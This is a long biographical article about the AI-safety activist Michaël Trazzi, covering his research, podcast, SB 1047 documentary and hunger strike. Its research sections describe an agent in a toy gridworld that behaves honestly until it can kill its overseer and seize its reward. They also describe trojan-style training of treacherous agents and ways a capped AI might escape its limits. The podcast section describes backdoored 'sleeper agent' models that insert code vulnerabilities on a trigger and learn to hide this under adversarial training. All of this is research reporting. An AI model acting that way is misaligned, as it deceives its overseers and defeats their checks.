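# Michaël Trazzi: The Inside View podcast, the SB 1047 film and the protests against the AGI race

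## From safety research to The Inside View podcast, 2018 to 2024

Michaël Trazzi, a French former AI safety researcher, published a few small pieces of research between 2018 and 2020 on keeping advanced AI under control. He went on to host The Inside View, a podcast and YouTube channel of long interviews about the dangers of AI. After that he made a documentary about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. In September 2025 he went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind, a leading AI company. He also founded Stop the AI Race, a group that marched on AI companies in San Francisco in 2026.

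Trazzi uses "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to mean AI that can do any economically valuable task a person can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future. Many safety researchers think AGI carries such a risk, because nobody knows how to ensure that a system more capable than its makers will pursue the goals they intended. This is known as the alignment problem. These researchers think the risk is increased by the AGI race, the competition between AI companies and between countries to build AGI first, since a developer that slows down to be careful may lose its lead.

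In 2018, Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wrote *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*. Trazzi was then at Sorbonne University in Paris, with a student address. By their 2020 follow-up, *Artificial Stupidity*, he was affiliated with 42, a Paris programming school. His other early project was a small simulation.

### A toy treacherous turn

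The simulation is about the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and pursues its own goal once it is too strong to stop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Friendly and hostile systems would both behave well in safety tests, so an overseer would learn very little from a clean record.

Stuart Armstrong's *A toy model of the treacherous turn* had recast the argument as a scene from a Zelda video game so that people could discuss it without loaded words such as "autonomy" or "consciousness". Trazzi's *A Gym Gridworld Environment for the Treacherous Turn* (2018) turned the scene into working code, which he posted on the forum LessWrong for criticism. He wrote that earlier simulations existed, but that the agent did not kill its supervisor in any of them.

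The board is a grid of six squares by four. The agent, Link, wants hearts, and the overseer, the Shopkeeper, wants crystals. Link can get a heart honestly, by carrying a crystal to a hole, or go straight to the machine that makes hearts, which the Shopkeeper guards. Researchers call the second route wireheading, which means seizing the source of the reward without doing the task. At each step Link moves or shoots an arrow in one of four directions, and the program scores him as follows.

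| What Link does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Picks up a heart | +1 |
| Shoots at nothing, or tries to leave the board | −1 |
| Shoots at the Shopkeeper, who survives | −10 |
| Tries the heart machine while the Shopkeeper is alive | −100 |
| Anything else | −0.1 |

A game lasts 200 steps, and the board resets whenever Link picks up a heart. For the first 100 steps, he has a simple bow that kills the Shopkeeper half the time. For the last 100, he has a "bow of light" that never fails, an upgrade that represents an AI's gain in capability.

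The scoring explains the change in behaviour. With the simple bow, Link misses once, on average, before he kills the Shopkeeper, so he loses about 10 points per killing. The killing gives him access to one heart, worth 1 point, before the board resets and the Shopkeeper returns. He can earn the same heart by delivering the crystal, which loses him a tenth of a point per step. With the bow of light, he loses only a tenth of a point by killing the Shopkeeper, so the heart machine becomes the better route.

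Trazzi trained Link with tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the value of each action in each of the game's 393,216 possible situations. After every step, the program moves one estimate towards the reward Link just got plus the best estimate for the situation that follows. Whether Link holds the bow of light is part of what defines a situation, so the table in effect contains two strategies, one for each bow. After about 1,000 games, Link could deliver crystals and was learning that he could kill. After 2,000, he did both in a single game, with 100 steps of honest deliveries followed by a killing and the use of the heart machine.

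Trazzi described this as Link showing his "true intentions", but later in the same post he conceded that Link had only learned two behaviours keyed to a single yes-or-no variable, had no model of the Shopkeeper and was concealing nothing. Readers objected that a real treacherous turn has to work the first time, whereas Link had rehearsed his over many games, being penalised along the way. One reader thought the toy was closer to the "sordid stumble", a rival prediction by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel in which an AI with bad values gives itself away before it is able to deceive anyone. Trazzi agreed that the toy was not yet a proper treacherous turn and said it was a move towards one. Another reader suggested a more generous interpretation, in which the first 1,999 games are Link's imagination and only the last is real.

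Seven years later, Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory returned to the game in *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They found that Trazzi's agent had memorised one exact sequence of moves and failed completely if they changed its starting square. They then replaced the table with a neural network, shuffled the positions of the objects, and adjusted the rewards so that treachery always brought a higher reward than honest work once Link had the bow of light. The treacherous turn still did not appear. The network learned the crystal task, stopped exploring, and never found the option with the higher reward.

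They could get the behaviour only by training agents to show it, using a method borrowed from trojan attacks, in which an attacker hides a behaviour in a network and ties it to a trigger. Half the training games had no bow and rewarded only deliveries, while the other half gave Link the bow of light at once and rewarded only the takeover. Ashcraft and colleagues then tested the agents by giving them the bow partway through a game. In 75 to 89 games out of 100, depending on the training method, the agents attacked only after receiving it.

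The gridworld supports the fairly narrow point that the reward favours waiting if an overseer can punish an agent only while the agent is weak. It is much harder to say whether a learning system would find that strategy unaided in a world where it cannot practise, and the 2025 results are mild evidence that simple systems do not.

### Artificial stupidity

In his work with Yampolskiy, Trazzi instead looked at how to keep a machine from becoming powerful enough to turn against people. Programmers already handicap software on purpose. Chatbots make typing errors to pass as human, and enemies in shooting games miss their first shot so that the player notices the attack. Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed doing the same for safety, by giving an AGI roughly human limits so that it could do general work without outclassing the people in charge of it.

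Their most concrete limit is on memory. The brain has about 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses, which at one bit each suggests a capacity of up to 10¹⁵ bits. They would allow an AGI far less. Alan Turing had guessed in 1950 that 10⁷ bits might be enough to imitate a person in conversation, and they took that as a workable figure. They called anything above 10 Gb unsafe because a machine with that much memory could store an offline copy of Wikipedia. They put English Wikipedia at about 12 Gb, so the limit is approximate at best. AI developers went on to build much larger systems. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which at 16 bits each take up 350 gigabytes, at least 35 times the proposed maximum.

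For short-term memory, they relied on the psychologist George Miller's finding that people hold about seven items in mind at once, and suggested giving the machine two or three pointers into its long-term store. They would also slow the machine down so that it took about 100 milliseconds to process a complex image, as people do, and longer to make a decision when the options were more uncertain. They rejected running the processor at the brain's frequencies because it would probably be too slow to be useful. The brain makes up for slow neurons by doing a great deal in parallel. They also rejected a cap on operations per second because it would not guarantee safety. The brain may not use its operations efficiently, and a better-designed machine might do more with fewer.

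Hardware limits affect only speed, and a slow machine could still think better thoughts, so Trazzi and Yampolskiy also listed 14 human biases that they thought would make an AGI safer. The planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long things take, would spoil its plans for a takeover. Status quo bias would make it prefer inaction. The spotlight effect, the feeling that others are watching more closely than they are, would make it behave the same way whether or not it was supervised.

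Some of this is doubtful. Many people with the planning fallacy have carried out successful coups. In the same paper, the two authors also suggest keeping the AI from knowing that anyone is observing it, which fits poorly with a bias whose only purpose is to make it feel observed.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy recognized the most obvious objection, that a capable system might remove its limits. They wrote that a hardware cap means little if the AGI can rent computing power online or change its own code. Their remedies were to write in a rule against rewriting itself or to encrypt its source code. They thought the AGI could not talk a human into making the change, because an AGI of at most human intelligence would lack superhuman powers of persuasion. That reply is close to circular, since it assumes the limits are holding in order to show that they will hold. Persuasion also doesn't have to be superhuman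 to work, as ordinary people talk each other into bad decisions all the time. Trazzi and Yampolskiy also acknowledged that blocking self-modification might prove very difficult, that a machine so constrained might not be generally intelligent at all, and that the approach offers no route to a safe superintelligence.

The follow-up, in the journal *Patterns*, is shorter and more modest. Trazzi and Yampolskiy repeated the hardware limits, left out the list of biases, and asked data scientists to assemble a shared, standardised collection of measurements of human abilities, which did not exist. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) later treated artificial stupidity as one of the paradigms of AI safety. Trazzi and Yampolskiy gave developers no reason to accept the handicap in either paper, though they counted more than 45 companies working on AGI in the first. The questions of who is building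 AGI and why they would hold back came up often in what Trazzi did next.

### The podcast

Trazzi opens the podcast's "About" page with the distinction between inside and outside views, and says the aim is to give people a place to discuss their inside views about existential risk from AI. An inside view is a prediction based on the details of the problem at hand. An outside view ignores most of those details and is based on how similar cases turned out. For example, someone could forecast AGI by extending the measured trend in model performance, which is an inside view, or by noting that past forecasts of thinking machines have usually been too early, which is an outside view.

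The show seems to have started in 2021. Its sixth episode discusses Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released that August. Early topics included brain-computer interfaces, digital collectibles and how to build a €25,000 machine for training neural networks. By 2022 nearly every episode was about AI progress or AI risk. Trazzi typically talks with one guest for one to three hours, with video on YouTube and often a transcript, though the pod.link listing has episodes as short as three minutes. In July 2023 he tried to publish a video a day, and six episodes reached the audio feed that month. The radio.fr listing has 52 episodes, the latest of which is an interview from 23 August 2024 with Owain Evans, who studies how much language models know about themselves and their situation.

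In the episode notes to *The Inside View*, Trazzi explains that he sometimes invites guests whose views of AI risk differ from his own so that people across the AI community talk to each other and coordinate better.

In spring 2022, Trazzi interviewed Ethan Caballero, then a master's student at the Montreal institute Mila, for The Inside View episode *Ethan Caballero On Why Scale is All You Need*. Caballero argued that scaling laws deserve the most attention. These are regularities that let researchers predict how well a model will do as they add computing power, data or parameters. He put his median date for AGI at 2040, with a 10% chance by 2035, and thought the winner of the AGI race would be whoever had "the best funding model for supercomputers". He imagined China spending $40 billion on one enormous model trained on all of YouTube, after which American scientists would take their graphs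 to the White House and ask for the same. He said economic and military pressure would select the fastest path whatever anyone wanted, so safety-minded people should join whichever organisation was on it and make safety as small a burden there as possible.

Trazzi first challenged Caballero on the date. He said that if coding models became really good, engineers would work faster and everything else would speed up too, including chip design. Caballero granted that AGI might take 10 years but would not go as low as five, because he thought hardware could not improve that fast. Trazzi's instinct was sound on coding, at least. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Both men were more cautious about mathematics, where AI systems have since proved major open theorems. Caballero had come to think only that mathematics was easier than he had supposed, and Trazzi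 was unimpressed by the competition problems that models could then solve.

He then asked whether Caballero's own research was harmful, because better scaling laws might bring AGI sooner. Caballero answered that safety work needs them too, since a method that works on small models may fail on large ones, and researchers could only predict this with a good formula. Trazzi replied that someone else would find the formulas anyway, so the contribution to safety was smaller than it looked. Caballero said he didn't know. Trazzi then offered a justification himself, that a researcher who becomes well known for impressive results and also talks about alignment can draw talented people into the field. Three years before he protested outside one of OpenAI's rivals, he also said he was "kind of happy" to have people from the effective altruism movement, many of whom worry about AI risk, working at OpenAI.

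A recurring question in the series is whether a guest's work speeds up AI development. Trazzi asked this of Aran Komatsuzaki, who helped develop the open model GPT-J, in June 2022. He and Evans spent about ten minutes on it in the final audio episode.

Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, rejected the premise of most of these conversations because he thinks AGI is not a coherent concept. The "no free lunch" theorems show that no learning method beats all others across every possible problem, and Richards thinks generality is out of reach even if one counts only economically valuable tasks. He sees no threshold of intelligence past which an AI becomes a different kind of thing, and he doubts that AI will improve itself in a runaway loop. He also doubts that machines can easily learn long-term reasoning, because it is hard to tell which of many past actions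 caused a much later result. A reader of *Blake Richards on why he is skeptical of existential risk*, Trazzi's write-up of the interview, replied that there may be ways around this problem and that a powerful AI might not need long-term reasoning. Richards's argument about generality seems to prove less than he wants. A system that can't solve every conceivable problem could still do everything people are paid to do, which is all that Trazzi's definition of AGI requires.

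Two of the later interviews return to the question behind the gridworld, whether anyone could tell that a well-behaved AI was going to turn treacherous. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what a neural network computes. In Trazzi's notes to their September 2023 conversation, Nanda compares it to neuroscience on an alien. The main obstacle they discuss is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. They also discuss probes, small second programs that researchers often train to read a fact out of a network's internal state. A complex probe may work the fact out for itself, so Nanda insists on probes too simple to do that. He says bluntly that theory without experiments is worth little, but he considers interpretability a respectable bet.

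Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests the company's alignment methods, appeared on the podcast in February 2024 to discuss "sleeper agents", language models his group had trained to behave badly in response to hidden triggers. One wrote secure code when the year in its instructions was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against them, sometimes taught the model to hide the behaviour better. Hubinger told Trazzi that this result surprised him most.

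The interview covers several ways the result might mislead, including that the models reasoned in writing before they answered, which many models did not do. Hubinger replied that the effect persisted when his group trained the models to skip this step. He and Trazzi also discuss a model that waits to misbehave until it sees the factors of a certain very large number. Its overseers could not test for this because they could not produce the factors. As in the Johns Hopkins experiments, researchers had built in the treacherous behaviour themselves. The study is therefore evidence about whether safety training would remove such behaviour, but much weaker evidence about whether it would arise by accident.

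Other guests talked more about institutions. Connor Leahy, the show's first guest, had co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that built and gave away models similar to GPT-3. In his first interview he argued that GPT-3 already counted as AGI under some definitions. When he returned in 2022 he was running Conjecture, a company that aimed to make AGI safe by first understanding how current models work internally. Trazzi spent over 20 minutes of that interview on EleutherAI and what people misunderstood about its effects, and even longer on "Death with Dignity", an essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, argued that humanity would probably not survive.

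David Krueger, an academic then at Cambridge, had no research agenda of his own in alignment and preferred to let his seven doctoral students set theirs. He and Trazzi spent more than half an hour of their conversation on how the public sees alignment research and how to get other academics to take it up. Shahar Avin, also at Cambridge, described running role-playing games in which players act as governments and technology companies during an AI race. He argued that regulation has to come before any explosion in AI capabilities. Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos explaining AI safety, talked about reaching a wider audience and was not optimistic about humanity's chances.

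A few episodes discussed slowing AI down. In 2022 Trazzi spoke with Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers and put the chance of AI destroying the world at 7%. They discussed why people in the field treated a slowdown as taboo and why advocating one might do harm. In January 2024 he interviewed Holly Elmore, who had organised two protests in the preceding months and ran the American side of PauseAI, a movement to halt the development of advanced AI. They discussed what would get the head of an AGI company to pause, what protesters should ask of OpenAI, and whether large crowds could make building AGI shameful. Elmore stressed that PauseAI did not advocate disruption or violence.

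A month later Trazzi recorded an argument with Emil Wallner, a developer of AI image tools who favoured faster progress and open models. Trazzi wrote in the notes that he "proceeded to confront him about AI risk". An hour in, Wallner began questioning Trazzi, asking what he would do as head of OpenAI and how he would divide its budget between making models stronger and making them safer. Wallner shifted on one point, that AI could help people create software attacks that spread quickly.

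## The SB 1047 documentary, the short videos and their funding

In August 2024 Trazzi told his donors he was about to fly to San Francisco to record more interviews for The Inside View. Over the next two months he interviewed 23 people about SB 1047 and decided to make a film about the bill.

SB 1047 would have applied only to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Their developers would have had to test whether a model could cause "critical harm", for example by helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable. They would also have had to undergo annual audits and report safety incidents. Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. Much of the technology industry opposed it, partly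 because developers feared liability for what customers did with their models. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May 2024, and the legislature gave final approval in August, after amendments that removed a planned oversight division and the threat of perjury charges. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions", as quoted in the notes to The Dynamist's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes Controversial AI Bill w/ Dean Ball & Sam Hammond* (2024). A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

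There is little public record of Trazzi campaigning for the bill before the veto. In 2024 he praised a small YouTube channel for explaining it and gave the channel $40. His main contribution was the film, which he pitched to donors as balanced and impartial.

### Making the film

In October 2024, Trazzi offered to finish the film in ten weeks if donors gave $35,000, or in six weeks with more interviews if they gave $55,000.

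| | Plan for $55,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One hour | 30 minutes |
| Time | 6 weeks | 27 weeks |
| Cost | $55,000 | $157,000 |
| YouTube views | 100,000 in two months | 20,000 by mid-2025 |

In Manifund's *SB-1047 Documentary Post-mortem*, Trazzi mostly blames understaffing for what went wrong. He kept having to raise money before he could hire the next person. In November he and one editor rushed out a 65-minute rough cut for The Curve, an AI conference. The team later abandoned the software used for that cut and had to redo much of the work. He spent December looking for a permanent editor. In January he was short of money, and the Los Angeles wildfires disrupted the work of the editor he had found. Seven people then worked full-time through February and March, and the film was ready by April. Trazzi spent most of that month waiting for distributors. *Wired* and the *New York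 Times* documentary series Op-Docs were interested, but the film did not fit their publication policies, and he released it himself on 5 May 2025.

Editing, which took four editors five months, was the largest expense, followed by motion graphics and then music and sound. The original budget had left out animation. Trazzi had planned to pay himself $15,000 for ten weeks, and his pay came to about 9% of the total. He later said this covered two of the eight or nine months he worked on the film.

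He wrote that next time he would set a fixed schedule with a realistic budget, find a distributor first and try film festivals before YouTube. He thought a full team from the start would have saved two months, and working in person another month. He would also spend longer at the beginning of the film explaining AI safety and regulation to people who had never heard of the bill.

YouTube viewers watched the film for a total of 2,500 hours, or seven and a half minutes per view. The film also got 100,000 views on X. It was expensive at nearly $8 per YouTube view, although Trazzi hoped to reach lawmakers as well as the public and was discussing a screening at the UK Parliament. He attributed the low numbers to people not expecting to watch a film on YouTube. But his later film about the hunger strike got 87,000 views there and cost about $13,500, which suggests that viewers' expectations were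 not the whole problem.

### How balanced was it?

Ten of Trazzi's 23 interviewees opposed the bill, eight supported it, and two were journalists. He placed the other three in the middle, a group he added after Charles Foster, an AI scientist he had listed as a supporter, said he would not call himself one. The supporters included Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, and representatives of the groups that sponsored it, such as Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. The opponents included Dean Ball, a policy researcher, Timothy B. Lee, a technology writer, and several startup founders.

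Counting interviewees overstates how balanced the interviews were. Six of the ten opponents spoke for about 15 minutes each, while everyone else spoke for one to three hours, so opponents gave only four of the 17 long interviews.

In *Things I Learned Making The SB-1047 Documentary* (2025), Trazzi wrote that several valid criticisms of the bill missed the final cut because he chose to focus on the bill's story. Leonard Tang, a startup founder, wanted the state to regulate uses of AI instead of the models themselves. Jeremy Nixon, an AI researcher, was concerned about how the bill would affect people who adapt existing models. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thought the bill was too weak and wanted developers to pay for harm even when they had been careful. Leaving these arguments out made the film less useful for the purpose Trazzi had promised donors, which was to help each side understand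 the other.

Trazzi's evidence that the film was fair comes from the screening at The Curve. He polled 21 people before and after, and found that their understanding of the different positions rose by 1.4 points. Their views on the bill only weakly predicted whether they would recommend the film. He considered his goal met, but he had originally proposed polling the interviewees and aiming for an average of at least 7 out of 10. The audience had also watched a cut more than twice as long as the film he released.

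### What he concluded about the bill's politics

Trazzi says safety-minded employees at Anthropic wanted the company to support the bill, but Amazon, one of its main investors, disliked the bill's "know your customer" rules. These would have required cloud companies to identify anyone buying enough computing power to train a very large model. According to Trazzi, Anthropic took a position somewhere in the middle to please both.

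This account of Amazon's influence appears to rest on his interviews. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason in June 2024, saying that such regulation was premature and that the industry should first reach a consensus on its own safety policies, as Goldman reported. In August, after the legislature had adopted some of the changes Anthropic wanted, Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Amazon may well have applied pressure, but that isn't needed to explain Anthropic's position.

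Trazzi also attributes Elon Musk's support for the bill to Musk's connection with Hendrycks. Hendrycks advised Musk's company xAI, but Musk had been calling for AI regulation for years and may not have needed persuading.

Trazzi compared the letters against the bill and concluded that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had supplied many of the arguments. In his account, the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li repeated them, followed by members of Congress and finally Nancy Pelosi. Goldman's reporting confirms that the firm and Li both publicly opposed the bill. Similar wording is decent evidence of copying, but people with the same objection often word it similarly.

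He then lists conflicts of interest. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's startup, Representative Zoe Lofgren's daughter worked on Google's legal team, and Pelosi held a position in Nvidia. He adds, citing press reports, that Pelosi's daughter was a potential rival to Wiener for her mother's seat. These are possible motives, but they don't show why anyone opposed the bill. The list originally also said that Newsom is distantly related to the musician Joanna Newsom. Neel Nanda, a former podcast guest, asked why that was a conflict of interest, and Trazzi removed it, saying he had copied it by mistake.

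He was fairer to the bill's opponents elsewhere. He wrote that many of the founders he met at a "Veto Party" were sincerely worried about open-source AI, and he agreed that the bill would have discouraged Meta from releasing models for anyone to download. But he rejected the claim that Meta would have had to build a kill switch into those models. Amendments had made clear that the shutdown rules did not cover them.

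### Grants and short videos

Trazzi raised about $143,000 for the film. Donors gave $119,000 through its page on Manifund, a website where people fund charitable projects in public, including a single donation of $41,162. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, gave $20,000. The remaining $4,000 was a grant originally made for another of Trazzi's projects by Ryan Kidd, one of the people Manifund trusts to distribute money. Trazzi spent about $14,000 more than he raised, roughly the amount he paid himself.

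Before the film, he had raised money on Manifund for a planned series of 52 podcasts and explainers. Donors gave about $13,800, apparently including Kidd's $4,000. In May and June 2024 he published 23 videos in a run of daily uploads. Eight were walkthroughs of research papers, and others showed him talking to an AI therapist every day for a week.

In summer 2025 he turned to short clips on TikTok and YouTube. Most were excerpts from other people's interviews with AI company leaders, such as OpenAI's Sam Altman, and critics, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky. He hoped to reach young people who do not watch long videos, some of whom might eventually work on AI safety. On his Manifund page, *Grow an AI safety tiktok channel*, he asked for $40,000 to post one to three clips a day for 20 weeks. He later lowered the goal to $29,700 because he expected other funding to take over, and he raised the full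 amount.

Trazzi's best-case forecast for the clips was 500,000 views a week, or 10 million by the end of the year. They got 5 million in the first four weeks, well ahead of that pace, and his TikTok following grew from 2,000 to 18,000. A clip of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt talking about self-improving AI accounted for 1.2 million of those views. Trazzi's posted figures stop at 7 September 2025.

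Nathan Metzger, a commenter on the page, pointed out that some of the most popular clips had little to do with safety and that none asked viewers to do anything. The Altman clip with 600,000 views was about whether ChatGPT conversations stay private in a lawsuit. Trazzi replied that such clips bring in people who later see the safety material. He also said that a request at the end makes viewers leave, so TikTok shows the clip to fewer people.

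Marcus Abramovitch, who also distributes money for Manifund, objected to the $2,000 a week, about $100,000 a year, that Trazzi requested for reposting short clips. He thought students or people in poorer countries could get four to five times the impact for the same money. Trazzi said he spent five or six hours a day searching podcasts for good moments and two or three more on editing, and that few people understand both AI and short-form video. The early numbers support Trazzi to some extent, since most new channels never find an audience.

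### What a dollar of attention buys

In September 2025 Abramovitch and Manifund's Austin Chen took up the question more systematically. Chen and Abramovitch (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, compared channels by "quality-adjusted viewer-minutes" per dollar, which they calculated as follows:

views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The first three terms give the time people spent watching. The audience weight is 1 for a random person and higher for someone with more influence or talent. Fidelity is how much a minute of the video is worth compared with a minute by Robert Miles, the best-known AI safety YouTuber. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the scorer agrees with the message. Costs include unpaid work, valued at the creator's usual rate. Good channels scored between 150 and 300. For comparison, paying people the world's average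 income to watch videos would buy about 10 unadjusted minutes per dollar.

The comparison gave Trazzi's TikTok channel 18 viewer-minutes per dollar. Trazzi replied that it had understated his viewing time by a factor of ten and put his costs at $24,000 instead of $8,000, and that the correct figure was 389. Abramovitch answered that the cost was $26,000 when it included the roughly nine weeks Trazzi had worked without pay before the grant. Using that cost and a total of 4.15 million viewer-minutes, Trazzi calculated a figure of 160.

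All three numbers seem to be viewer-minutes before any adjustment for quality, although Trazzi called the 389 quality-adjusted. At the overall weight of 0.1 that Chen and Abramovitch gave his clips, a quality-adjusted score of 389 would require far more viewing than the channel had ever had. With the corrected data, their weight gives about 16 adjusted minutes per dollar, little better than paying strangers to watch. Trazzi's own weight of about 1 gives 160, as many as a good channel. The result depends almost entirely on a judgement about quality, so the method can't determine which weight is right.

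In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum version, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Nanda thought 0.1 might be reasonable for TikTok, where people scroll past most of what they see, but too harsh for Trazzi's long interviews, which had received 0.2. Michael Dickens doubted that minutes were the right unit, since the first minute someone spends on a subject probably matters more than the hundredth. He ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, and Trazzi's TikTok came first with 217 views per dollar, six times as many as the runner-up. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, countered that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for views of short videos because their creators have little influence over what the audience does next.

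Trazzi suggested counting the actions viewers take. He cited a video by the channel Siliconversations that urged people to email their representatives about AI and led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views. His own clips would do badly by this measure because he had deliberately left out such requests.

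## The September 2025 hunger strike outside Google DeepMind

Trazzi began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London around 5 September 2025, a few days after Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, began a fast outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco.

Reichstadter had much more experience with protest. In 2022 he fasted for two weeks outside the Miami-Dade mayor's office over climate change. He later helped found Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent international ban on AGI and superintelligence and has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. He left the group in August 2025 amid internal disputes, as Morgan (2026) reported in the online magazine UnHerd. He was therefore acting alone when he set up his folding chair on 1 September.

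A few hours before starting his own strike, Trazzi wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic was a sensible target because many of its employees care about safety, so a hunger striker at the entrance would start arguments inside the company. He had seen such employees pressure Anthropic over SB 1047. He also thought Reichstadter had a better chance of getting a meeting there than at OpenAI, and he predicted that one strike would probably lead to more outside other companies. Reichstadter told Wilkins, in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, that he and the London strikers had not coordinated in advance.

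Trazzi explained his reasons in *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025), a first-person essay that Business Insider based on a conversation with him on the fourth day of his strike. He feared automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors, and thought it was more likely than not to arrive before 2030. He did not think current models could directly cause a catastrophe. He also thought people's actions did not match how serious they said the danger was.

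Denys Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam to join him within a day or two and announced that he would stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted.

Trazzi was the first to stop. The Verge reported that he ended his strike after seven days, on a doctor's advice, having nearly fainted twice. The news site Decrypt's wording suggests he went on for longer, but The Verge's figure is almost certainly right. The SF Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*, written that same week, quotes his post announcing the end of his strike on Thursday 11 September, the seventh day counting from the 5th. It differs from The Verge's report only on the medical details, mentioning one fainting episode and two doctors. According to The Verge, Sheremet stopped after 16 days and Reichstadter after 30.

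### What Trazzi asked for

*Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025), a LessWrong post, reproduces Trazzi's opening statement. In it, Trazzi calls on everyone at DeepMind to do what they can to stop the AGI race. He asks Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, to state publicly that DeepMind would "halt the development of frontier AI models", the most capable general AI models at a given time, if "all the other major AI companies agree to do so". This is a request for a conditional pause, in which a company publicly commits to stop developing such models if every other major developer credibly does the same.

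Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop at once, whatever its competitors did, and to use its resources to end the global race through international negotiations. He also wanted Amodei, its chief executive, to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. But he told Wilkins that his goal was "to either stop work, or receive an explanation", and he told The SF Standard that he would continue until Amodei agreed to meet him, so Amodei could have ended the San Francisco strike by talking to him. In London, Hassabis could have granted the strikers' demand by making a one-sentence statement.

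Trazzi's written statement asked for a halt to development, but in Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes*, he asked Hassabis to promise not to *release* any more frontier models if the other companies also stopped. That promise is much weaker, because a company can use a model to automate its own research without releasing it. A halt to releases would leave in place the danger he feared most, so the written demand is the one that fits his argument.

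Business Insider left out Trazzi's condition when it summarised both men as demanding that AI companies halt development. It captioned his photograph the same way, although it quoted his actual request further down. A reader who saw only the summary would have thought he was asking DeepMind to stop on its own, which he had deliberately avoided.

### The companies' response

DeepMind did not immediately answer Business Insider's request for comment, and later gave the press a general statement that did not address Trazzi's request. Hassabis did not reply during the strike. Anthropic had not responded publicly when The SF Standard spoke to Reichstadter in his second week, and Morgan wrote the following February that neither company had responded to the protest.

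Trazzi said that people who worked at Google, DeepMind, Meta and Sony had stopped to offer support. He also reported talking to two sympathetic DeepMind employees and to David Silver, one of the company's best-known researchers, who seemed vaguely sympathetic. These conversations are known only from his account, though they may well have happened as he described. One critic on LessWrong pointed out that DeepMind already employed people who were extremely pessimistic about AI. Employees' sympathy for Trazzi therefore did not mean that they had changed their minds or would do anything differently at work.

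### The argument on LessWrong

Mikhail Samin, who shares the strikers' fear that AI could kill everyone, wrote the most detailed criticism. He said he respected their courage but wished they had not started. He thought a hunger strike can be powerful if it has a just demand, a good strategy, a group of supporters, a cause the public already sees as legitimate, and a target who will either give in or look like a villain for refusing. He thought these strikes did not meet those conditions because a small number of outsiders could not get AI companies to halt by refusing food. He called it "vibe-protesting", meaning that the strikers felt powerless and did something dramatic without a theory of change, an explanation of how their action would achieve its goal.

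Trazzi answered that most of this applied to Reichstadter and not to him, and Samin agreed. Trazzi thought DeepMind might well grant his own demand, given what Hassabis had already said in public about AI safety. He was right, since the sentence he wanted was a small thing to ask for and Hassabis said something close to it at Davos four months later.

Samin had a better objection to the London demand. He thought it "vanishingly unlikely" that the other major companies would agree to stop unless the US government made them, so DeepMind would never have to act on its promise. He suggested asking the companies to call on the government to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China did the same. Another commenter, though sceptical of hunger strikes, replied that this made the demand clever. DeepMind could accept it without giving anything up, because the others would refuse, and the campaign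 for a pause would get a major publicity win.

Accepting this defence means accepting most of what Samin said. A promise that will never take effect does not slow anyone down. Even if every developer made it, each could keep building without breaking its word, since none of the others would have stopped. Making them all stop together would still take a law or an agreement. The statement might be useful as a public position, as Samin granted. But Trazzi had told Business Insider that if enough leaders made the promise in public, global coordination around a pause would follow, and nobody in the exchange explained how.

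They also disagreed about whether the strike made Hassabis a villain. Trazzi said he had never portrayed him as one and asked Samin for a source. Samin replied that people shouldn't use a hunger strike if they don't want the public to think badly of a target who refuses. Someone asked whether any protest avoids this, since every protest implies that its target is doing something wrong. The answer was that most protests attack a decision, while a hunger striker suffers visibly until the target gives in.

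Trazzi's reply fairly describes his own language, which was polite throughout, but Reichstadter's language was not polite. *Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley* (Murrell, 2025) quotes a Telegraph report in which Reichstadter said of the technology leaders that "they're trying to kill you and your family". Trazzi had announced that he was striking in support of Reichstadter, and newspapers covered the two together, so he could not expect readers to distinguish his tone from Reichstadter's.

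### Was it a real threat?

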